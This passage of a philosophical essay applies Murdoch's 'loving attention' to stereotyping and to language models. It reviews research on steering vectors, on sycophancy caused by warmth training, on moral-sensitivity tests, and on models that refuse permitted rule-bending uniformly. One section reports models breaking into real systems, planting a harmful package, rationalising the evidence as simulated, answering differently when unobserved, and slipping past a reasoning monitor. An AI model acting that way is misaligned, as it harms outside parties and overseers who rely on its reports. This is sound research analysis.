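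Clarke argues in her book that a liberal democracy needs not only laws but also citizens with what Murdoch called the liberal spirit, a readiness to see other people as "having a right to exist and to have a separate mode of being". The postwar picture of the free chooser supports this spirit up to a point, because it treats everyone as a source of value whom no church or ruler may overrule. But someone who thinks that people are easy to understand has little reason to be curious about them. Clarke points out that someone can sincerely agree that others deserve respect yet feel quite differently in their presence, particularly if raised to see them as inferior. Murdoch's alternative is to assume that there is always more to people than we have understood, and so to expect our idea of a stranger to be incomplete.

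Clarke accepts that this defence succeeds only for people who already think of political progress as progress towards a society of free and equal people. She uses Murdoch's picture to support an attitude among citizens, not to design institutions or policies, so her defence leaves Nussbaum's demand for just institutions and laws unmet.

It might still help Helen if it taught her to doubt her first impressions. Whether it would depends on how people actually learn, and Clarke's support comes mostly from close reading and from novels. Helen's curiosity would also need some restraint, since the man in the lift presumably doesn't want to be part of anyone's moral education. She would treat him justly by taking as little notice of him as she would of a white man in the same suit.

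### When everyone shares the distortion

M could have asked a friend who knew D, but if everyone Helen knows has the same picture of Black men, her friends will only confirm it. Even loving a Black person might not be enough. Hernandez imagines a white woman whose best friend is Black and exceptionally calm. She knows this friend too well to see her as an "angry Black woman", yet she may go on seeing other Black women that way. This is awkward for Murdoch, who wanted us to come to know people one at a time, because the woman's attention has corrected her picture of her friend without changing the stereotype.

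Trying not to notice race does not solve the problem either. Being Latino may give the family in the park a good reason to avoid the police, and an observer who refused to notice their ethnicity would understand them less well.

Hernandez recommends two practices that a person can take up alone. The first is what Al-Saji calls hesitation, a pause in which people can begin to question what they think they are seeing. The second is mindfulness, which Emily McRae takes from Buddhist philosophy and describes as the ability to place one's attention and keep it there. Both are close to what Murdoch recommended. But Hernandez gives no evidence of how well they work on racial perception, and a pause helps only if something better comes to mind during it.

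Helen would probably have to get something better from other people. When a distortion seems to be shared by "everyone", that "everyone" usually leaves out the people it is about. Yancy knew what was wrong with the look he got in the lift. W. E. B. Du Bois wrote that Black Americans are always looking at themselves through the eyes of others, and Charles Mills adds that they have to work to separate that view from their own and recognise it as false. Some have also developed concepts that other people can use. Patricia Hill Collins calls certain stereotypes of Black women "controlling images" because they help to justify keeping those women in particular roles. A white reader who learns the phrase may start to notice such images in a film she already knows well.

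Murdoch can accept this, since she thought that concepts shape what people can see and that a whole society can lack the concepts it needs. Nora Hämäläinen's *Murdoch on Ethical Formation in a Changing World* places the individual's progress towards the good within a history in which shared ideas of the good keep changing. So Helen can correct a distortion that her neighbours share, but she will probably use concepts that other people worked out, and she will have to read or listen as well as look.

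She can't end the stereotyping Yancy faces, because he will meet somebody else in the lift tomorrow. MacIntyre's complaint is strongest here, because Yancy needs many people to change, and they are unlikely to do so through separate, individual moral effort.

But social reform wouldn't fix everything either. Hernandez describes Yessenia, an Afro-Latina woman who plays softball with friends. An opponent runs into her and injures her arm. Her teammates notice, but she leaves the field and the game continues without anyone asking how she is. People had stopped to check on white players who were knocked over. Yessenia's injury strikes the players as less important, though they don't seem to be applying any particular stereotype to her. A league could make a rule about injuries, but somebody would still have to care enough to ask about her arm.

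### People who think too little of themselves

Yancy knows that other people's picture of him is false, but some people come to believe what others think of them. Suppose Ruth's family brought her up to put everyone else first. She knows how each of her relatives takes their tea, but when someone asks where she would like to eat, she says she doesn't mind, and by now this is true. Murdoch would have people turn their attention away from themselves, and Ruth has been doing that for forty years. The feminist worry in Sabina Lovibond's *Iris Murdoch, Gender, and Philosophy* (2011) is about people like Ruth, whose trouble could get worse with more unselfing.

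Other features of Murdoch's view strengthen the objection. Blum notes that Murdoch, unlike Plato and Aristotle, identified morality with concern for others, and that she didn't think virtue was good for the person who has it. So if Ruth's devotion is wearing her out, Murdoch can't object, as Aristotle could, that real virtue would be good for Ruth too. Feminist philosophers who developed an ethics of care drew on Murdoch's idea of attention to a particular person. But much of their work stresses relationships of mutual care, whereas Murdoch usually describes someone who looks at another person and is not herself looked at. Nussbaum says that loving vision also includes "a willingness to permit oneself to be seen", which Ruth has had very little practice at.

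A defender of Murdoch can reply that self-effacement may be a false picture of the self. Ruth may have plenty of the anxious self-concern that Murdoch wanted to quieten. She watches her relatives' faces for signs of annoyance, partly to check how she is doing. It is also false that her wishes don't count. Murdoch asked people to recognise that others are as real as they are, but recognising her sister as equally real means little if Ruth herself counts for nothing.

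Simon, in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, sees himself through a stereotype. Nussbaum points out that he has learned to doubt that he is capable of commitment or goodness because straight society treats him as a sex addict. His honesty with Axel shows that he is wrong about himself.

Clarke gives a more general version of the reply. On her reading, Murdoch wanted people to experience the value of others without slighting or subordinating their own. Murdoch rejected moral outlooks in which a person matters only as part of some larger order. In an essay on T. S. Eliot, she insisted that "there are certain things which cannot be done to human persons". Clarke illustrates the kind of outlook Murdoch rejected with Bessie Head's story "The Lovers". Tselane lives in a village where families arrange marriages to fit what they take to be the order of the universe, and she falls in love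 with a man whose family has chosen someone else for him to marry. "My training has told me that people are not important in themselves," she tells him.

This reply shows that Murdoch doesn't recommend Ruth's condition, but it is less helpful about how to cure it. Ruth's picture of herself came from outside, like Helen's picture of the man in the lift, and it doesn't flatter her. To correct it, she would presumably have to ask herself what she wants, and Murdoch distrusted that sort of self-examination. Murdoch could allow Ruth the simple self-knowledge she allowed M. Tselane's story suggests another way, which Murdoch might have preferred. Tselane starts by finding that Keaja has become important to her "as a person", not by deciding that she herself matters. After that, she can no longer make sense of what she was taught in training about people in general, including herself.

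In an unpublished postscript to "On 'God' and 'Good'", Murdoch also wrote that one may think it right to coerce oneself into being good, but not to coerce somebody else. This bears on who may recommend unselfing to whom. Ruth's brother may decide that he thinks about himself too much, but if he says the same of Ruth while she is clearing away his plate, he should get up and help her. A friend who asks Ruth where she would like to eat could wait for an answer other than "I don't mind".

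## A proposal to build loving attention into language models

Helen picked up her fear of Black men from films and news reports. A language model, a computer program that learns to predict and produce language from large amounts of text, picks up associations from writing that contains the same stereotypes. In *Morality in AI* (November 2025), Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak suggest using Murdoch's idea of attention to change how these programs handle moral meaning. The paper is exploratory, and they call it work in progress and report no experiment of their own.

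Bombaerts and his co-authors complain that developers redesign the inner workings of language models to make them cleverer but mostly add morality afterwards. One moral program, Delphi, draws on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Developers also ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Bombaerts and his co-authors want to supplement such methods by building moral sensitivity into the design. They use Murdoch's theory as an illustration and don't claim it is the best one for the job. It suits them partly because she thought moral learning never stops, and partly because "attention" is already the name of a central component of language models.

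Others had made the connection before. Delisse, in a 2024 master's thesis at Eindhoven, experimented with shifting a language model's associations for normative-descriptive words towards loving attention. The 2025 paper mentions this work but gives no results from it. Graves, in *Moral Attention Is All You Need* (2025), argued that research on moral attention could extend computational attention to include "the moral dimension of human experience". *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024) applied Murdoch's idea of distorted vision to computer vision.

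### What "attention" means in a language model

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training tends to place words with related uses near each other, so "noisy" ends up closer to "loud" than to "Tuesday".

A word starts with the same vector wherever it appears, which is not much use for a word like "her". Attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. Vaswani and colleagues built their 2017 design for language models around this formula:

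softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The model computes three further vectors for every token. The query represents what information would help to interpret the token, the key represents what information the token can provide to other tokens, and the value is the information it passes on. Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results, so a higher total means a closer match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, stops the totals from growing too large. Softmax turns each token's totals into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V mixes the values in those proportions, and the model adds the result to the token's vector.

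In the sentence "D came in singing, and M thought her noisy," suppose "her" scores 2 against "D" and 0 against "M", ignoring the other words. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so "her" gets most of its new information from "D". The model repeats this through many layers, and by the end the vector for "her" may also reflect the singing and the noise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the overall effect as giving more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one.

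This shares one feature with Murdoch's attention, selection. M has to notice some things about D and let others go, and the model weights some words more heavily than others. Bombaerts and colleagues base their comparison on this functional similarity. They say that the model's "attending" is matrix multiplication and has nothing to do with consciousness.

But Murdoch used "attention" as a term of approval, while in a language model the word is neutral, because the same formula operates whether the model is writing a fair account of D or a nasty caricature. Training sets the weights to whatever helps predict text. If people who mention a girl's accent usually go on to sneer at her, giving the accent a lot of weight will help the model predict the sneer. The model also has nothing like M's jealousy to struggle against. Whether a machine could attend in Murdoch's sense is a separate question,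 but the shared name is no reason to think it could.

### Turning M's new words into a vector

The most concrete part of the proposal relies on an older discovery about word vectors. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", which suggests that this direction captures something like gender. Bombaerts and colleagues apply the same method to the words M used for D. They subtract the vector for "noisy" from the vector for "gay" and call the result a loving attention vector. They do this for four of M's changes and average the results. Adding this average to the vector for a person should represent the person as someone attending lovingly would see them.

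The proposal gives no numbers, so this table uses invented two-number vectors to show how the method would work. The first number is how favourable a word is, and the second is how lively it is.

| M's old word | M's new word | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| vulgar (−0.7, 0.2) | refreshingly simple (0.5, −0.1) | (1.2, −0.3) |
| undignified (−0.5, 0.3) | spontaneous (0.6, 0.7) | (1.1, 0.4) |
| noisy (−0.4, 0.8) | gay (0.7, 0.7) | (1.1, −0.1) |
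| tiresomely juvenile (−0.6, 0.4) | delightfully youthful (0.6, 0.7) | (1.2, 0.3) |
| **Average** | | **(1.15, 0.075)** |

Suppose a text calls a man cruel, and "cruel" is at (−0.9, 0). Adding the average shift moves it to (0.25, 0.075), a mildly favourable position near where a word like "firm" might be. The proposal actually adds the shift to the vector for the man, not to the adjective, but once the model has mixed "cruel" into the man's vector, the shift would offset it in much the same way.

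The proposal also describes loving attention as ongoing. This may mean adding the shift repeatedly, but the arithmetic doesn't specify when to stop. Adding it again moves "cruel" to (1.4, 0.15), making it more favourable than "delightfully youthful".

### Generosity without a second look

The main objection to the proposal is that the man may really be cruel. M's words changed because she looked at D again. The vector stores the result and applies it to people nobody has looked at, so everyone gets the same increase in favour whether or not they deserve it.

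M's revisions are also a poor sample to average, because they all favoured D. When Anna looked again at her uncle Frank, she found his remarks to her daughter's friends worse than she had thought. Suppose she went from calling them "cheeky" (−0.1, 0.6) to calling them "demeaning" (−0.9, 0.2). Adding that shift of (−0.8, −0.4) to M's four brings the average down to (0.76, −0.02). "Cruel" would then move only to (−0.14, −0.02) and stay slightly unfavourable. A few more cases like Anna's could cancel the shift altogether. If attending justly to people sometimes improves our opinion of them and sometimes worsens it, no single vector on this scale can represent it.

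Averaging also loses most of what M learned about D. In the table, the shifts in liveliness differ from word to word and nearly cancel out, while the shifts in favour add up. The result is close to pure approval, which the program can add to any description, as if Hare had been right about words like "rude". Real vectors are much richer than these, so more might survive, but an average keeps what the changes have in common, which in M's case is mostly approval.

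Bombaerts and colleagues see some of this. They expect later researchers to need something more complex than an average. They quote Murdoch's phrase about substituting "one set of normative epithets for another" and take her to mean that M's change went deeper than that. They also worry that vector arithmetic could reduce a moral practice to "mere stylistic preference adjustment", and that Murdoch gives little guidance on how to respond lovingly to someone like a violent dictator. They say the vectors need not make a model always speak nicely, but they don't explain what would prevent this.

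### Experiments with similar vectors

The proposal depends on moral meaning having some regular structure inside language models, and there is evidence that it does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research that identified moral categories from a model's internal vectors. But it also cites findings that these representations are brittle, and that models' abstract principles can differ from their judgments of particular cases.

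It is harder to know what a given vector represents. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built directions for moral, grammatical and economic goodness by subtracting one set of adjectives from another, much as one would build a loving attention vector. In an OpenAI model, the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.58. Sentences' scores on the two directions had a correlation of 0.80, although the moral scores had almost no relation to people's ratings of the grammar. So the direction meant to measure good grammar apparently measured a good deal of moral goodness too. The moral and economic directions did not overlap in this way. A vector made from M's adjectives could similarly pick up something besides love, such as politeness or a more literary vocabulary, since "refreshingly simple" is a more polished expression than "vulgar".

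The nearest thing to a real trial comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal vectors as it processed the stories, and averaged the vectors for each emotion. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions from each result, which gave them a vector for each emotion, including "loving". They could add the "loving" vector to the model's internal vectors while it was answering somebody.

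Adding the vector made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. One test message came from a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without the vector, the model politely suggested coincidence and asked how many paintings had not come true. With the vector added at a tenth of the usual size of the model's internal vectors, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and advised the user to paint sunrises after storms. When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model rejected the belief more bluntly than usual. Across the whole test, subtracting it reduced sycophancy but increased harshness.

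This experiment doesn't test loving attention vectors, because the researchers built theirs from stories about characters who feel love, not from one person's fairer descriptions of another. Their vector also affected how the model treated the user, whereas M changed how she saw someone else. If M complained about D to a language model, a sycophantic model would agree with her and one using the proposed vector would presumably defend D, and either could be unfair. But the experiment shows that pushing a model towards something researchers reasonably call "loving" can make it less truthful, and Murdoch would have recognised the reply about the paintings as consolation.

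*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes another difference in its assessment of the Anthropic research. Emotions in people and animals reorganise what they attend to, whereas the vectors in Claude changed the output without reorganising attention in this way. For Murdoch that would be a serious loss, since M's love matters mainly because it makes her look at D again.

### Adapters, control tokens and rewards

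Bombaerts and colleagues suggest several other ways to build in loving attention. One is an adapter, a small trainable part that developers insert into a finished model instead of retraining all of it. It could alter the queries, keys and values, and so change which words influence which. Another is a control token, a marker added to the input that switches on a learned way of responding, such as writing formally. Bombaerts and colleagues imagine one that stands for care and justice.

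Changing the queries seems closer to Murdoch than adding approval, because it affects what the model picks out before it reaches a verdict. In the proposal's example, a query about refugees would look for signs of vulnerability, dignity or injustice. The model might then pick up the fear and danger that Katie Hopkins left out when she compared migrants to cockroaches. But it could also treat every refugee as a victim, including a dentist who is mainly annoyed about a form. That stereotype is kinder than Hopkins's, but Murdoch wanted people to see individuals.

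The proposal then pairs the query with becoming alert, the key with focusing and the value with deciding. The pairing is strained, because a model computes all three together for every token in every layer, while M became uneasy about her view of D well before she revised it. The proposal acknowledges that the pairing needs more analysis.

Developers could also train the model on pairs of responses to the same situation, one self-centred and one loving, and reward it for preferring the loving one. They could penalise morally insensitive answers more heavily during training, too. But the people judging the pairs would usually see only the text, so they could tell which description of D sounds more generous but not which is true of her. The pairs would have to include cases where the fairer response is less flattering, so that training rewards attention and not just generosity.

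Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, give a reason to take this problem seriously. They took real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

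Further training of any kind might have damaged the models, so the team also trained three of them on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so warmth itself seems to have caused most of the damage. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Warmth here means how friendly and well-meaning a reply seems, which is very different from a just and loving gaze. A supporter of the proposal could fairly say that the study shows only what happens when developers train for the wrong thing. But developers could easily do that by accident, because raters can recognise a warm tone at once but need knowledge of the person described to judge whether a description is just. Bombaerts and colleagues admit that they have no clear method for checking whether a model has improved morally, or for keeping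 new biases out. They also point out that people and cultures disagree about what matters morally, and end their discussion by asking whether we want large technology companies to be able to control our morality.

### Using the vector to prompt a second look

The best defence of loving attention vectors is that they could be one part of a process that also checks the facts. M doubted her first view before she replaced it. A vector could help prompt a similar re-examination of a model's first view, and another part of the process could judge whether that view was right.

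Suppose M tells a program that D is undignified because D hugged guests she had just met and talked over M's sister at lunch. The program uses the vector to find a more generous word, "spontaneous", and then checks it against what D did. The word fits the hugs but not the interruptions, so the program calls the hugs spontaneous and says that D interrupts people. For the cruel man, the vector yields "firm", but the program rereads the text, finds that he locked his dog out in the snow to punish it, and keeps "cruel".

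This goes beyond what Bombaerts and colleagues work out but is compatible with their paper, which briefly mentions "reflection layers" that would let a model re-evaluate its earlier decisions. It also fits an argument they cite from *Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency* (Bello and Bridewell, 2025), that any computational account of moral agency has to include self-control. Bello and Bridewell had complained earlier, in *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017), that AI researchers had come to think of agency as acting to maximise reward and had lost touch with the ordinary idea of an agent who can be held responsible. M had to stop herself enjoying a caricature of D, and a program would need some comparable way to hold back its first description, or the check would come too late to matter.

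The Anthropic study also suggests that a model can tell a user an unwelcome truth while its "loving" vector is highly active. A user told Claude that they had stopped talking to most people because only the model really listened. The vector was highly active both in the finished model and in an earlier version that lacked its later training. The earlier version called the connection meaningful and expressed some concern, while the finished model told the user directly that cutting off family was a warning sign. Sofroniew and colleagues did not show that the vector caused either reply, but its activity evidently didn't prevent the blunter one.

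This defence keeps the vector but reduces its role, since most of the moral judgment now happens in the check. A developer might get the same result by instructing the model to consider a more generous description and see whether the facts support it. The vector would be worth having only if it produced fair descriptions that the instruction missed. The program should also try the shift in reverse, because a description can be too generous. Harriet Gavender called her husband's nine years of deceit a "scrape" when she needed a harsher word.

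Researchers could test this with pairs of short stories. In one story, the details would support a more generous view of a character, and in the other they would support the original criticism. A model that attended better would revise its description only in the first story, while one that had merely become more generous would revise it in both.

Even a model that passed would have trouble with M, because all its information about D comes from M, who is jealous of her. It can compare M's adjectives for D with her anecdotes, but M chose the anecdotes too. Before suggesting any new word for D, the model would do better to get M's account of what D said at lunch and what M's sister had said just before.

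## Language models that miss or discount what matters

A program that helps M think again about D has to distinguish details that matter, such as D's interruptions, from those that don't, such as the menu at lunch. This is close to what Murdoch means by moral perception. Researchers who test language models study a similar ability, which they call moral sensitivity: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation.

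Most tests of language models don't check whether the model can notice what matters morally. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that almost all of them used scenarios in which somebody had already selected the relevant facts. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information. A typical question might be whether Anna should ask her uncle to leave because his remarks upset her daughter's friends. Whoever wrote that question has already noticed the remarks and their effect on the friends, which is most of what Anna would have to notice herself.

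### Testing whether models notice

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) also tried to test whether language models notice what is morally relevant. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3) and members of the public did five tasks for each of twelve short scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered, reached an overall judgment, and said what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better of each pair.

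The first experiment used scenarios from published research. No model did worse than the public on any task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a log-odds score of 0.33 relative to the public, which means judges would prefer its list of features to a person's about 58 times in 100.

For the second experiment, the team wrote twelve new scenarios, with the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones and no loaded words marking them, and recruited professional philosophers and 586 new judges. This time three models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. DeepSeek scored −0.14, Gemini −0.21 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, which means that judges would prefer Claude's list to one from the public only about 41 times in 100. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. But no model differed reliably from the public in giving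 reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of these tasks.

This result fits Murdoch's view, because the models reasoned acceptably and mainly had trouble noticing what there was to reason about. But the differences are modest and rest on twelve scenarios. Kilov and colleagues also used only the best human answer to each scenario, favouring extensive and persuasive ones. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal on its own, but different people answered the second time and may have been better at the task. The judges' opinions also set the standard, so a model gains little by noticing the daughter upstairs with her door shut if most people would overlook her.

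### Newer models

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by several of the same researchers. It used 1,000 scenarios and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the relevant features of a scenario, then did so again after the researchers added clutter such as irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or a stranger's chat history. The researchers turned the lists into vectors and measured how similar they were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

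Lists for two unrelated scenarios scored about 0.61 on average. Lists for the same scenario with and without clutter averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently had little effect on which features they were. A far smaller model, included as a check, sometimes scored no higher than unrelated scenarios would, so the measure can detect failure.

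Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, writes that on this test moral sensitivity to short written cases "basically seems solved". The models have probably improved a lot, but the new test measures whether a model's answer stays the same, while the old one measured whether people thought the answer was good. M's first opinion of D would have passed the new test easily, because she would have called D vulgar regardless of irrelevant details such as the weather. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving the same generic answer to everything would also get a perfect score. They also had no human group, and relied on earlier research for the claim that models do well on uncluttered cases. Lazar adds that models beat philosophers at identifying relevant features, but in the one published experiment that included philosophers, no model reliably beat even the public at this.

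Low scores can also be misleading. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, asked models to recover the premises of well-known arguments in ethics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.51 out of 1, but 0.66 when the researchers told it how many premises to give. Some of the earlier pessimism about models may have come from similar misunderstandings of the task.

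Irrelevant text can change the moral choices some models make. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional texts, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral choices. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant texts made all four models less likely to choose the right action. The average drop was over 30% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. GPT-4.1, the only large model, was affected less, and its judgments of other people's behaviour showed no reliable change.

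The larger 2026 study used the same texts, and its models did well at listing what mattered. Those models were mostly much bigger, but listing what matters is also a different task from choosing what to do. Anna's brother David, for example, could have written an excellent list of what mattered about Frank.

Lazar says that whoever summarises a real situation in under 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. His lab has started working with first-person video and has 190 labelled clips, but no human group for comparison. A test closer to Murdoch's interests would check whether a model noticed anything morally important in two years of recordings from Anna's dinner table.

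### A model that explained away the evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its working notes that the internet it was using was a simulation. At one point it remarked that a website's defences seemed real and that going ahead would be wrong if they were, but one step later it was again fairly confident that they weren't. When real security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

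Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about 1% of the time. The investigators also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It accepted that they might in up to 88% of its answers soon after it settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

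This resembles the way Charles Arrowby hears each refusal as hesitation. In both cases, a picture forms early, and later evidence against it is interpreted to fit. The comparison is only an analogy, though, because in Murdoch's account a false picture protects and consoles an anxious self, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5 has such a self.

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve ego, is that the model was repeating itself. A language model produces each word from the text so far, including its own earlier words, so once it has written "simulation" many times, it is likely to write it again. Anthropic found what it calls a "momentum effect". When a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing in the text, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own steps followed the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. The model may have first guessed that it was in a simulation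 because many training tasks are simulations. The instructions had also ruled out internet access, and the separate copies saw the evidence without that context, so comparing 79% with 1% probably overstates the bias.

Momentum doesn't explain everything, because the errors also tended to favour finishing the task. In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its assigned target and attacked a stranger's system. When Anthropic replayed this case with unmistakable evidence that the new targets were real, the model left them alone but always looked for others that might be simulated. When the instructions let it give up without penalty, it gave up every time soon after losing its target. Training could give a model a tendency to finish tasks, and that tendency could distort how it interprets evidence without any vanity or fear. Anthropic looked for a single cause in training and didn't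 find one.

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators told it that its operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. This result looks a little more like vanity, but training could also teach a model to give reassuring answers to the people in charge.

Anthropic was investigating its own product and relied heavily on language models to classify the material. In July it said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

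The false picture could mislead an observer too. A monitoring program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half of them when it could see only the actions. Similarly, M's friends might judge D better if they heard what D did at lunch before they heard M's interpretation of it.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%, respectively.

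### What attention would require of a machine

Murdoch's account seems to require at least four things of anyone who attends: a continuing inner life, desires that something outside can redirect, concepts that deepen, and love. A machine might have each of these, lack it, or have something that does the same job whether or not it feels like anything.

M's inner life matters because her whole change happens there, over a long time and unseen. A language model also has internal states that never reach its output. In about a fifth of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, Anthropic's tools picked up internal signs of "real", though these tools can show things that aren't there and Anthropic calls the evidence weak. The model's continuity is weaker than that of M, whose change of mind about D doesn't come from someone summarising her past thoughts. During the long run, software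 twice condensed the record so that the model could carry on, and after the second time the model's willingness to admit real-world harm jumped from almost nothing to about 40%.

Better memory might be a good enough substitute for a language model building up habits of noticing. But it wouldn't show that the model experiences anything, and M's struggle to stop enjoying a caricature seems to involve experience. Murdoch could make that struggle convincing by appealing to her readers' own lives, but nobody can do this for a language model.

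Developers can redirect what a model pursues. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more practice at tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones where the right response was to stop. After this training, its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a ten-point scale, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5. The developers did the redirecting, but outside help doesn't rule out a real change of attachment, since a friend had to nag the jilted man into joining the choir. However, he came to care how the concert went, and we can't tell from a lower score whether the model cares about anything.

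A functional equivalent would be enough for the people whose systems a model might break into. They need something that reliably interrupts the model's pursuit of a task, whether or not the model wants anything. Murdoch would have hoped for the model to stop because it noticed those people. The research model did this once, when it recognised a real company's name and stopped. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays.

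A third incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, shows how a model can have a concept without applying it. The model knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. But when asked who had given the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not extend that far. This resembles Murdoch's distinction between knowing how to use a word and grasping it more deeply.

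A single question arguably deepened the model's grasp in seconds, while M needed much longer, but the next conversation starts from the old understanding unless developers store the lesson or train on it. Murdoch tied this kind of learning to a person's history, so that courage means something different at forty than it did at twenty. A model has a series of versions instead. If each version used "authorised" more wisely than the last, the result would be equivalent to such learning for most practical purposes, though no single model would have undergone the change.

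Love is the hardest of the four to attribute to a machine. The strongest reason to do so is that love, for Murdoch, is largely patient interest in what someone is really like, and a model can ask its twentieth question about D as readily as its first. But this patience takes the model no effort, and Julius King shows that someone can notice a great deal about people without caring about them.

If a program gives M fair advice about D, it may not matter to D whether the program loves her. But Murdoch designed her example so that D gained nothing from M's change of heart, and Murdoch still thought M had done something worthwhile. If people judge a program's equivalent of love only by its results, they will leave out what the example was meant to show.

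Lazar's aim is more practical. He reports a growing view that AI systems probably need something functionally equivalent to moral character. For him, character means knowing right from wrong, being disposed to act on that knowledge, and having a moral outlook coherent enough that both carry over to unfamiliar situations. This would be valuable in a program that works unsupervised, but a machine could have it without attending to anyone in Murdoch's sense.

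### Seeing without vanity

If the ego is the main obstacle to seeing clearly, we might expect an agent without one to see very well. A language model would avoid some of M's mistakes, because it has no son whose wife it could think beneath him and no need to resent D for being young.

But Helen's fear of the man in the lift had little to do with her ego, and a model can learn the same association from text. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary of research up to 2025, describes a study in which every model showed gender bias. In the same study, models trained on English favoured personal autonomy, while those trained on Chinese gave more weight to family and social harmony.

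Later training can add other distortions. Lazar's lab asked models to help people get round rules, some reasonable and some absurd or unjust. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Lazar thinks the models can tell the difference, so he blames the way developers train them. Murdoch might have recognised these uniform refusals as convention.

A model may also find it harder than M did to suspect itself, because M knew that mothers-in-law get jealous. Even a model that recognises its bias may be rather like the man by the fire, who has found out something true about himself and stays where he is. When Anthropic told the research model that its reasoning had been biased, the model agreed at least partly every time, but it changed its conclusion in only 28% of its answers.

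People who study a model have an advantage over M's friends because they can replay the same moment a hundred times, changing one sentence each time, to see what makes a difference. That may partly make up for the model's limited ability to check its own judgments, provided somebody thinks of the right sentence to change.

So an agent without vanity would probably see some things better than M did, and miss others for reasons unrelated to vanity. Murdoch's account gives no reason to expect such an agent to make fewer mistakes overall, because it focuses much more on the ego than on other sources of error.

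### What building a seeing machine does to its builders

In *And Then the Hammer Broke*, Andre Ye uses Murdoch to ask about the people who build machine vision. Ye starts from the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway's criticism of the "god trick", the claim to see everything from nowhere. Someone admiring a photograph of a distant planet, for example, easily forgets that a particular instrument recorded it and that somebody chose the colours.

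Ye's answer borrows an example from Martin Heidegger. A carpenter stops noticing her hammer while it works, and sees it as a particular object when it breaks. Machine vision systems break too. Researchers first wrote rules for recognising things like houses and dogs, but the rules failed because such things vary so much, so they began collecting large, varied sets of accurately labelled pictures. When a system does worse on some faces than on others, its builders have to look for what went wrong, even if they only want a better product.

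Ye connects this with Murdoch's idea that fantasy distorts what people see. A father who has always pictured his son as a businessman may be unable to see that the son could live well as a philosopher. Patriotic language can likewise obscure what a soldier is doing when he hunts an enemy. But anyone who builds a machine to do the hunting has to collect pictures of "enemies" and label their heads. Ye thinks spelling the task out like this gives people a chance to see what they are doing.

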